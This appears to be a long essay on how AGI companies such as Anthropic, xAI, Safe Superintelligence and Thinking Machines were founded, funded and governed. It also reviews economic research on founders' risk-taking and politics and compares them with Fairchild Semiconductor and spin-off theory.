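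In 2018 Amodei proposed that any company or government wanting access to OpenAI's AGI should have to respect democracy and human rights. Other managers objected that OpenAI couldn't judge whether governments met that standard, and the proposal failed. Years later, as head of Anthropic, he refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) describes the dispute. Amodei seems to have long believed that whoever builds powerful AI should decide who may use it.

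The remaining complaint was about Altman. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her history of OpenAI, Hao (2025) writes that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and his habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement. These faults are common among executives, but Amodei thought they could endanger humanity in Altman's case because he expected OpenAI to build something powerful enough to do so.

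Amodei has given a slightly different account. In a 2024 podcast he denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products, and pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The two accounts are compatible if he objected to how Altman handled the deal rather than to taking Microsoft's money.

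In a friendly public statement in December 2020, OpenAI thanked Amodei and said the departing group would probably focus less on products and more on research. But someone who often spoke with Anthropic's founders at the time told The Information that opposition to Altman held them together, and described a group of adults saying in all seriousness that Altman would end the world. Amodei had also clashed with Altman and Brockman over who should run important projects, so the split was partly a struggle for control, like the one with Musk in 2017.

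### The case for one more company

If Altman was the problem, the group could have gone to a university or campaigned for regulation. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* explains why it built models instead. Large models behave differently from small ones, and the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticize another's answers, also work only with capable models. Researchers who want to study these problems before they become urgent therefore need access to the best models, which cost too much for a university to train.

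The founders also hoped to influence their competitors. Amodei argues that if a careful company succeeds, its rivals will have to copy its precautions to keep their customers, employees and reputations. He calls this a "race to the top." In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks. Governments were asking for such commitments at the same time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

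The argument about research is strong, but it doesn't quite show that safety researchers need to own the company. They could study a rival's best model if the rival gave them access, or work on a model slightly behind the frontier. Anthropic's founders had already tried working inside someone else's lab and concluded that its leaders could overrule them. Owning the lab solved that problem but also added another competitor.

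Their own record at OpenAI also shows how hard it is to separate safety from speed. Hao points out that several of OpenAI's most valuable advances began as safety projects. These included the study of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Many of the people most worried about AI felt that Altman had used their work against its purpose. But a safety team or a safety company that makes models more useful should expect somebody to use them.

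Staying at the frontier also requires an enormous amount of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had committed to about $800 billion of computing by October 2026. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this doesn't work. The group that founded Anthropic had planned to focus less on products, but the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

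### Who paid for it

Investors who worried about AI led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn led the first, in 2021. 凤凰网 lists Demis Hassabis, who was running one of Anthropic's main competitors, among the other early backers.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in April 2022, and about $500 million of it came from his companies. He was an effective altruist who said he was getting rich to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and prosecutors said he had bought the Anthropic stake with FTX customers' money.

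Anthropic had no obvious way of knowing this in April 2022, when much larger investors also trusted FTX. Amodei told a journalist in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. That decision mattered because the shares soon passed to a bankruptcy estate that had to sell them to whoever would pay.

The estate held about 8 percent of the company and sold in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the price as $884 million, but that covers only the first sale. A second brought in about $452 million, so the total was

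$884 million + $452 million = $1.336 billion,

or roughly 2.7 times the original $500 million. The money helped to repay FTX's customers what their accounts had been worth when it collapsed. If the estate had kept the shares, and later funding rounds had diluted its stake to 2 percent, it would have owned about $40 billion of Anthropic on the first day of public trading.

Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic would have been very profitable, but that doesn't excuse it. Unlike Tallinn, who risked his own money, he put the risk on FTX's customers without their knowledge.

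### An "outdated term"

The founders' ties to effective altruism go well beyond these investors. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei advised the foundation and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Anthropic's founders now distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with it and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". A longtime colleague of Dario's told The Information that he doesn't consider himself part of the movement either. The founders had an obvious reason to drop the label, as many people in technology did after FTX collapsed, but their denials may also be partly true. Some employees who expected an effective altruist organization were surprised to find ambitious researchers building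 superintelligence.

Still, the founders act a good deal like effective altruists. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. By d'Ancona's figures, they held shares worth an average of $26.7 billion each when trading opened, so the pledge would be one of the largest charitable commitments ever if they keep it.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders wanted someone without a financial stake to be able to overrule people who had one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes their solution, a body of five "financially disinterested" members who can choose a growing share of the board.

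The trust owns a single special share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The directors supervise the executives, who run the company. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To block the release of a model, they would have to appoint directors willing to do it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

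The four trustees in late October 2026 were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

One seat on the trust was empty. The original five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, included the head of an effective altruist organization and Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Only Shah remains. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Bernanke and Fontaine know more than most AI researchers about running institutions in a crisis, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

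The trust was also slow to use its main power. All four of its directors seem to have been in place for only about a month, from April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. In early October, loops found that the trustees still hadn't replaced Kreps. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive normally decides ties, so the vacancy gave Amodei the deciding vote, even though the trust was meant to be able to overrule him.

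It is harder to find out who can overrule the trust. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* quotes an earlier corporate charter that let shareholders rewrite the trust's powers. From November 2025, this required 85 percent of the voting power, or a combination that included three quarters of the founders' voting shares. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such provision, according to loops, so any remaining way to dissolve the trust was probably in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The terms were still secret that October, while Anthropic was seeking investors, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

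### What the share listing changed

The November 2026 listing gave Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported they planned. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what:

| Group | Votes after the listing |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors |
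| The seven founders, jointly | 50.1 percent on other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Holders of ordinary shares | The other 49.9 percent, however many shares they own |
| Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote comes from one share that they own through a joint company. They decide how to vote it by majority, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. If they can't agree, the share follows the public vote. It disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

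Lichtenberg's figures also show how far these votes exceed the founders' ownership. Each founder has about 240 million shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company. The seven therefore own roughly

(7 × 240 million) ÷ (846.8 million ÷ 0.05) ≈ 10 percent.

After giving away 80 percent of their shares, Anthropic's seven cofounders would own about 2 percent of the company and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Musk asked for a similar majority at OpenAI in 2017, and Brockman and Sutskever told him it could lead to a dictatorship. Anthropic's version is safer than his, since seven people share the vote and that vote doesn't elect most of the board. But the cofounders are very close, and two are siblings, so it depends on them continuing to disagree when they should.

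Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees own stock worth an average of $59 million each at the opening price, by d'Ancona's count. They may well use their votes responsibly, and many have pledged to give away half their shares. But if the trustees ever tried to stop something very profitable, the people with the most to lose could overrule them.

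The trust should become more important as the founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when the founders' special share disappears, the directors will start serving staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder. For now, the trust's control over the board exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange requirement to have an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on the company's nominating committee.

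### Szilard's example

Dario Amodei identifies with Leo Szilard rather than Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Szilard is the better fit because he urged other physicists to keep their results secret before he drafted the letter from Einstein that helped start the American bomb project, and the push for secrecy at OpenAI looks a lot like the same idea. VandeHei finds it unclear whether Amodei sees China or Altman as the reckless rival he wants to beat.

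Szilard's reason for building a bomb turned out to be wrong. American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. By then the army controlled the project. After Germany surrendered, Szilard tried to limit the bomb's use, his biographer William Lanouette told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. About seventy scientists signed his petition, which apparently never reached President Truman. Amodei could answer that this lack of control is why he wants to run the company himself, but control wouldn't have kept Szilard from overestimating Germany.

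Profiles of Amodei published in 2026 differ mostly on whether his certainty is a virtue. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political group that Anthropic funds, told The Information that Amodei is extremely principled and neither cynical nor opportunistic. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who hasn't invested in Anthropic, said a noble mission lets people justify almost anything. d’Ancona calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality", and quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, calling Amodei "an ideological lunatic" after their dispute over military uses.

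Before putting money into Anthropic, a Silicon Valley investor wrote in private notes that Amodei didn't really seem to care about making money, and listed this as an unusual risk. The notes are useful evidence because the investor had good reason to judge him accurately and wasn't trying to impress anyone. They suggest that greed isn't Amodei's main motive, but they don't show whether his judgment is good. Another investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, and several complained that they had almost no influence over him.

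### Three more companies

Musk announced a rival to OpenAI in 2023. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking ally of Microsoft and was training its models to lie, by which he mostly meant political correctness. He registered xAI in March, about two weeks before signing an open letter that asked labs to pause work on their most powerful models for six months.

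Musk's theory of safety was that an AI built to seek the truth would be curious, and would keep humanity around because a universe with people in it is more interesting. But a curious AI could also keep people as specimens. Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good.

xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and a month later disclosed about $135 million from outside investors, so Musk didn't need much of other people's money to get started. It began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. Half of its twelve founders had left by the time of the SpaceX merger in February 2026.

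Sutskever objected to building products. When he started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he and his partners promised to work only on safe superintelligence, so that safety would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors gave them $3 billion in the first ten months. One of the partners, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025 after Meta tried to buy the company. That November, Sutskever said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually so that people could see what was coming, a view closer to that of OpenAI, the company he had left.

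While still at OpenAI in 2023, he also wrote a memo for its independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The memo is evidence that distrust of Altman extended beyond Anthropic's founders, and it is better evidence than anything a rival says now because neither he nor Murati had a competing company at the time.

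Murati criticized the industry more mildly when she launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In its announcement, the company complained that knowledge of how to train the best systems was concentrated in a few labs, and that people found these systems hard to adapt to their own needs. That July, still without a product, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. In October it released a tool for customizing other developers' open models. Two of Murati's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and another had already gone to Meta. According to press reports, Murati's vote on the company's board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, which would make her difficult to remove.

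## Do technology founders take more risk than other people, and what do they believe?

People who start companies seem to be somewhat more willing than others to risk their own money. But cautious people may also start companies because they are rich, can easily get their old jobs back, or overestimate their chances of success. Economists have tried to separate these explanations using records on hundreds of thousands of people. None of their samples consists of AGI founders, so the results can only suggest what to expect of those founders.

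### Norwegians who owned shares

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight argued that the people who start businesses are the ones who mind risk least. His argument implies that the boldest founders should do worse on average, because they will leave a safe job for a mediocre idea instead of waiting for an excellent one, as a cautious employee would.

In *Risk tolerance and entrepreneurship*, Hvide and Panos (2014) tested both claims with Norwegian government records. Norway taxes wealth, so its records show what people own. An earlier version (Hvide and Panos, 2013) describes the sample of 397,019 employed men aged 25 to 50 in 1993. About 17 percent of them owned shares in individual companies in the late 1990s, which the economists took as a sign of risk tolerance. Between 2000 and 2007, 6,307 of the men started a company and owned most of it.

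Of the shareholders, 2.88 percent started a company, compared with 1.32 percent of the other men. Shareholders were also richer and better educated, which explains part of the gap. Among men with similar wealth, income, education and work history, shareholders were still about 50 percent more likely to start a company. Men with large debts were also more likely to start one. The shareholders' companies performed worse, as Knight's theory also predicted, with about 25 percent lower sales and 15 percent lower returns on assets than the other men's companies.

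Overconfidence and risk tolerance seem to be separate reasons for starting a company. Hvide and Panos counted each man's trades, because investors who trade very often tend to overrate their own judgment. Frequent traders were more likely to start companies, but taking this into account hardly changed the results for risk tolerance. The effect of owning shares also remained when the economists accounted for thrill-seeking, using the horsepower of the men's cars as a measure.

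Owning shares is only an indirect measure of risk tolerance, because it could also reflect an interest in business. But people who know more about business should run better companies, and these men ran worse ones. A bigger problem is that researchers who survey people about risk mostly find no difference between entrepreneurs and everyone else, as Hvide and Panos acknowledge. And 97 percent of the shareholders never started a company, so being comfortable with risk is not enough to make someone a founder.

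### Clever teenagers who broke rules

Most self-employed people are not trying to build a large company. To better identify those who are, Levine and Rubinstein's *Smart and Illicit* (2016) looked at people who incorporated their businesses. Incorporation makes a business a separate legal entity and limits how much its owners can lose, which is most useful to people planning something large and risky.

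One study used a survey that has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were 15 to 22 years old. In 1980 they took an aptitude test and answered 20 questions about illicit activities, including shoplifting, fighting, drug use, gambling and trouble with the police. Compared with people who took salaried jobs, those who later owned incorporated businesses had scored higher on the test, had higher self-esteem and had broken more rules. They were twice as likely to have taken something by force and almost 40 percent more likely to say the police had stopped them. High scores and rule-breaking together predicted owning an incorporated business better than either did alone.

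Levine and Rubinstein warn against reading the rule-breaking as risk tolerance. In 2006, survey participants gave the price they would accept for an item with an uncertain future value, a standard measure of caution about money. Once the economists accounted for other traits, the answers were only weakly related to how many rules people had broken when they were young.

Of these studies, only theirs measures anything close to a willingness to harm or endanger other people, because its index of illicit activity includes theft and assault. But the index also counts gambling and drug use, which mainly endanger the person who does them, and it relies on what young people admitted to an interviewer. Nobody can infer from it how a founder would weigh a small chance of a disaster that affects strangers.

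An extra $100,000 of family income in 1979 (in 2010 dollars) also raised the odds of owning an incorporated business rather than holding a salaried job by more than 55 percent, even among people with similar traits and similarly educated parents. When people switched from a salaried job to an incorporated business, their annual earnings rose by an average of 29 percent of a typical salary, though the median gain was only about a third as large. The median business had two employees when its owner started working in it full time. Companies that raise venture capital have much more extreme results.

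### How often venture-backed founders earn nothing

A venture-backed founder usually accepts a low salary in return for shares that may become valuable when the company goes public or another company buys it. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, found that American founders received an average of $5.8 million from their shares, but almost three-quarters received nothing.

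Even those figures were probably too optimistic. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* with far more data, on 157,669 companies and 248,454 founders. The average payoff was about the same, $5.6 million after tax, but 88 percent of founders received nothing and the top 1 percent received 79 percent of the money. The economists think the older data left out many failures, because companies and journalists are more likely to report successes.

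The 88 percent combines two kinds of bad luck. In 81 percent of cases none of a company's founders receive anything, because it fails or because its investors are entitled to all the proceeds. Even at successful companies, 39 percent of individual founders seem to have left without shares. The proportion who are paid is therefore

0.19 × 0.61 ≈ 0.12.

Azevedo and colleagues assume that founders with no recorded shares got nothing, but several of Facebook's founders left before it went public and still became very rich. Even so, a failure rate of 81 percent would also be high.

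The average payoff is about $350,000 for each year of work, which would attract someone who cared only about average dollars. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that for a moderately cautious person with a typical salary, the same odds are worth giving up only about $28,000 a year. The second figure is much lower because most of the average comes from a few enormous payoffs, and a person who already has $500 million gains little from another $100 million.

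This calculation depends heavily on what the person already owns and could earn elsewhere. In their working paper *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2008) calculated how much different people should be willing to pay for the chance to be a venture-backed founder. The columns on the right show these amounts in millions of dollars for people with different starting assets. A negative number means the person would be better off keeping their job.

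| Attitude to risk | Salary available elsewhere | Has $1 million | Has $5 million | Has $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind risk | $300,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary caution | $300,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary caution | $600,000 | −1.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary caution | $2 million | −20.7 | −10.2 | −4.9 |

In the third row, a person with $1 million should stay employed, but an equally cautious person with $20 million should start the company. Hall and Woodward point out that this also helps explain why people who have sold one company often start another, since the money from the first makes it easier to afford a failure.

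### Why the same bet suits one founder and not another

Suppose a venture costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of paying $200 million. On average it pays $2 million, for an expected profit of $1 million.

Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling someone's wealth always adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. A person with these preferences would decide whether to take a bet by comparing the logarithm of their current wealth with the average logarithm of their wealth after the bet.

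A founder with $1.2 million will have $0.2 million if the venture fails and $200.2 million if it succeeds. In millions of dollars, the comparison is

0.99 × ln(0.2) + 0.01 × ln(200.2) ≈ −1.540, against ln(1.2) ≈ 0.182.

The founder should refuse. Taking the bet would be as bad as having their wealth cut to about $214,000 for certain.

A founder with $100 million will have either $99 million or $299 million:

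0.99 × ln(99) + 0.01 × ln(299) ≈ 4.6062, against ln(100) ≈ 4.6052.

This founder should accept, because the bet is worth about as much to them as a gift of $100,000. Both founders have the same preferences and information. Such a person should switch from refusing to accepting at a fortune of about $79 million.

The founder with $1.2 million would still start the company if they were indifferent to risk and considered only the expected profit. They would also start it if they had ordinary caution but overestimated the chance of success, though they would have to believe it was about 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Someone who knows only that a founder started the company can't tell whether the founder was wealthy, tolerant of risk or too optimistic.

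In the United States, the chance of starting a business barely changes with household wealth until about the 95th percentile, then rises. Wealth matters no more in industries that are expensive to enter than in other industries. People who will later inherit money are also more likely to start businesses now, so wealthy families must pass on something besides cash, such as contacts or confidence. Wealth may seem to matter little below the 95th percentile partly because the data combine people who have lost a job, who sometimes start a business because they have no alternative, with people who haven't. Within each group, the chance of starting a business generally rises with wealth.

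Lotteries provide a cleaner test, because winning is a matter of luck. *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a large lottery win in Taiwan raised the chance that someone would go into business for the first time by 1.5 percentage points. The effect came from people with high earnings but no savings they could easily spend. Younger winners start and expand businesses, while winners aged 55 and over cut back and retire, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *How Wealth and Age Interact to Affect Entrepreneurship* (2025).

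*How do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship?* (2025), a study of Spain's Christmas lottery, found that the companies people start after a windfall are larger, more profitable and longer-lasting. The Norwegian shareholders' companies did worse than average. So money and boldness both lead people to start companies, but with different results, probably because money helps people with good ideas carry them out, while boldness makes people less choosy about ideas.

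### What the AI founders had to lose

Few of the AI founders were in the position of the person with $1.2 million, and hardly any needed to invest their own money. Their finances at the time varied widely, though they are only partly public.

Musk was by far the richest. Forbes estimated his fortune at about $12 billion in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. The $38 million he says he gave came to

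$38 million ÷ $12,000 million ≈ 0.3 percent

of that. A person with $100,000 in savings who gave away the same share would part with about $320. The donation was generous, but it reveals almost nothing about how much financial risk Musk would accept. He was several times richer when he started xAI in 2023.

Altman had sold his first company, Loopt, in 2012 and made about $5 million. He kept his job as president of Y Combinator for more than three years after OpenAI began, so he had little to lose if it closed in its first year. Greg Brockman had just left a senior job at Stripe, which investors valued at $5 billion in 2015, and could probably have found another senior job within weeks.

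Sutskever was one of the two students in Hinton's $44 million auction and received 30 percent, or about $13 million before tax. By the logarithmic formula, that is still too little to justify the million-dollar bet in the example, but joining OpenAI didn't require such a bet. OpenAI paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing.

*Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020) shows that founders' cash pay normally rises sharply only once they have developed a product. The years before that are the riskiest, and people who could earn a lot elsewhere are less willing to start a company if those years will be long. In 2016, OpenAI had no product for sale, and its founders didn't know what one would look like. Donors funded it through this period, as investors later did for Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

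OpenAI's early researchers still gave up a lot of money by turning down offers from Facebook and DeepMind. By Hall and Woodward's figures, a person of ordinary caution who can earn $2 million a year shouldn't leave for a typical startup even with $20 million in the bank, and OpenAI offered no shares of its own. The researchers probably believed in the project, wanted to work with each other, and expected Facebook to make them another offer if it failed. These motives explain their choice better than greed or a love of gambling. Anthropic's founders could also count on other offers, because every large technology company wanted people who had led the work on GPT-3.

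DeepMind's founders took the most personal risk. Nobody has reported that any of the three was wealthy, and AI was so unfashionable in 2010 that a failed AGI company would have done little for their careers. But outside investors supplied the initial funding, and Hassabis's well-known research on memory would have helped him return to neuroscience. He probably risked a few years' salary and his reputation as a scientist.

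The founding of these companies is weak evidence that their founders love risk, because an ordinary, cautious person with Musk's money or Sutskever's job offers could have made the same choices. Still, DeepMind's founders may have been bolder than most people, and Sutskever was more optimistic, judging by his 2017 forecasts.

### Redistribution without regulation

The best survey of technology founders' politics contradicts writers' frequent description of them as libertarians, who want the government to do very little. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies and analyzed the 603 from people in the United States in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. Most were millionaires. Founders of companies that had closed were harder to reach,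 so the sample leans toward successful founders.

The founders were mostly Democrats. In 2016, 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton and 9 percent had supported Donald Trump. Large majorities favored higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 and favored universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. 76.5 percent did not agree that they would like to live in a society where the government provides only defense and police.

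But 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to have less influence. Their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. The survey also asked people to choose among four combinations of regulation and redistribution:

| The government should | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
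| Redistribute but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly but not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

In no other group did a majority choose redistribution without tight regulation.

The founders' opposition to regulation seems to go beyond self-interest, although regulation would cost them money. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked half the participants whether it was fair for Uber to charge more at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the founders, 93 percent of those asked about Uber and 96 percent of those asked about florists said the practice was fair, though few of them probably had a financial interest in florists. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists were being unfair. The founders were also more opposed than other Democrats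 to regulating oil, banking and health insurance.

A separate survey at Stanford found many of the same opinions among computer science students, who hadn't founded anything yet, but not among biology students. The industry therefore seems to attract people who already trust markets. Founders' arguments against regulation are then less likely to be only an excuse to protect their profits, though people can easily hold a sincere belief that also makes them richer.

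A few billionaires have more influence than 600 ordinary founders, and they may think differently. In *A Class for Itself?* (2021), the sociologist Hilke Brockmann, with Wiebke Drews and John Torpey, studied the 100 richest people in technology, using software to analyze their Twitter posts and the statements on their charities' websites. The billionaires expressed a more meritocratic view than ordinary American Twitter users, giving talent and effort more credit for success. They often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other very rich people did. Their attitude to democracy was inconsistent.

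AI companies all promise to make the world better in some way. If very rich people in every industry talk like this, as the finding suggests, a grand mission statement is weak evidence that a founder has an unusual ideology. But the finding is based on tweets and charity websites, which are publicity, and counting words with software doesn't show whether the writers meant them.

### Founders' politics since 2024

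Some of the best-known technologists have since moved toward Trump. The investor Marc Andreessen said a Democratic proposal to tax gains on unsold shares, which he claimed would kill startups, was "the thing that tipped me" in 2024. Azevedo and colleagues, who quote him, tested that claim and found that the effect depends on how the government treats losses. If founders got refunds when their shares fell, the number of people starting companies would rise by 12 percent, because the refunds would act as insurance. If they could only set losses against later gains, the number would fall by 38 percent.

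With full refunds, the share of founders who end up with money would rise from 12 percent to 44 percent. The average payoff would fall from $5.6 million to $4.7 million, and the largest payoffs would fall much further. A typical founder could reasonably want the tax that Andreessen opposed. Investors and billionaires speak for founders in public but don't always share founders' interests.

Among the founders of AGI companies, Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Altman, who used to support Democrats, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main political fundraising group in 2025. Dario Amodei had backed Kamala Harris and later quarreled with Trump's administration. A few donations can't show how thousands of less famous founders vote, and executives also have business reasons to stay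 on good terms with whoever is president.

Founders who change parties may not have changed their beliefs, since founders in 2017 already agreed with Republicans about regulation and unions. In July 2025 Altman wrote that he believed in "techno-capitalism", in which people make a great deal of money and society finds ways to share it widely. He thought the Democrats had abandoned this idea and called himself "politically homeless". This is very close to the combination that 60 percent of the founders chose in 2017.

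AGI founders disagree more about regulation than the founders in the survey did. Anthropic funds a political group that supports tighter rules. Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm fund a rival group, Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who favor strict state laws on AI.

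## How do these companies compare with earlier technology companies?

Silicon Valley founders were leaving their employers, keeping most of the shareholder votes and promising to improve the world long before anyone started an AGI company. AGI founders also often compare themselves with atomic physicists and geneticists, who weren't running companies. All these groups can be compared by asking who started the work, who paid for it, who bore the risk, what mission they claimed and who kept control.

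### Eight researchers leave Shockley

In 1957 eight young researchers quit William Shockley's laboratory in Mountain View, California. Shockley had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, the electronic switch used to build computer chips, but he was a paranoid and abrasive manager. According to *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017), the researchers first asked Arnold Beckman, who paid for the laboratory, to replace him. Beckman didn't, so they looked for a company that would hire all of them, and two bankers suggested that they start their own.

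Beckman warned them that people would see this as "a shameful act", the historian Leslie Berlin writes in an article kept by the Computer History Museum (2017). More than 30 companies refused to back them before Fairchild Camera and Instrument, which made aerial cameras, agreed to lend $1.38 million over 18 months. In exchange, it got control of the new company, Fairchild Semiconductor, and an option to buy all its stock for $3 million. It bought the stock in 1959, which the Computer History Museum describes as a windfall for the founders. Like DeepMind's founders, they became rich from the sale and then worked for the company that had bought theirs.

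The eight founders of Fairchild Semiconductor risked little besides their reputations. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American military contractors badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics, and Fairchild had transistors to sell within five months. DeepMind, by contrast, expected to wait more than a decade for a product. The eight also never claimed a grand mission, such as protecting the world from Shockley, their former employer. Berlin writes that they wanted to build silicon transistors on their own terms.

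Outsiders bore a risk that became known only decades later. In 1981 Fairchild discovered that solvent from its San Jose plant had leaked into a drinking-water well. State researchers found more miscarriages and birth defects nearby than expected, but they couldn't show that the solvent had caused them.

By then Fairchild had lost most of its best people. The parent company put too little money into new factories, and its main shareholder called generous stock options "creeping socialism". Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the original eight, left in 1968 to found Intel. Laws reports that by 1986 a family tree of the industry showed 125 companies descended from Fairchild. Some people from Fairchild became investors. Eugene Kleiner co-founded Kleiner Perkins, which later backed Google, and Don Valentine started Sequoia Capital, which has funded Safe Superintelligence.

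### Why employees leave to compete

*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviewed studies of cars, lasers, disk drives and other industries and found that the leading spin-offs were usually based on ideas the founders' employer knew about and didn't want. They seldom fit the simplest explanation for spin-offs, which is that employees learn a business and copy it, or hide a good idea from their boss and take it elsewhere.

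*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how disagreements within companies lead to spinoffs in the same industry. One of its cases is Olds Motor Works, an early leader in the car industry. The company's sales manager and chief engineer left in 1906 after the owners withdrew support for a new four-cylinder car at the last minute.

In the model, a company's managers have to choose a strategy, x. The best strategy is θ, which nobody knows. The company is worth

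v = A − (θ − x)²,

where A is its value with a perfect strategy, so small mistakes cost little and large ones cost a lot. Each manager estimates θ from what they have seen, and the company adopts an average of the estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager whose estimate differs from the company's choice by Δ believes the company is losing Δ² in value. If it costs k to start a new company, the manager leaves once

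Δ² ≥ k.

Suppose five managers have equal influence (the figures are invented). Four of them think the best strategy is 2 and the fifth thinks it is 8. The company chooses

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2,

and the fifth manager believes it is losing (8 − 3.2)² ≈ 23. If a new company costs 20, this manager leaves. With half of the influence instead of a fifth, the same person would have moved the company's choice to 5, seen a loss of only 9, and stayed.

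Perfectly rational people who shared all their evidence would end up agreeing, so Klepper and Thompson have to explain why managers keep disagreeing. They assume that one manager is better informed than the others, but the others don't know this. That manager gives their own evidence the most weight, while the others weigh everyone's evidence equally. A spin-off therefore requires someone with good ideas and too little power in the company, and usually an outside investor who can recognize those ideas.

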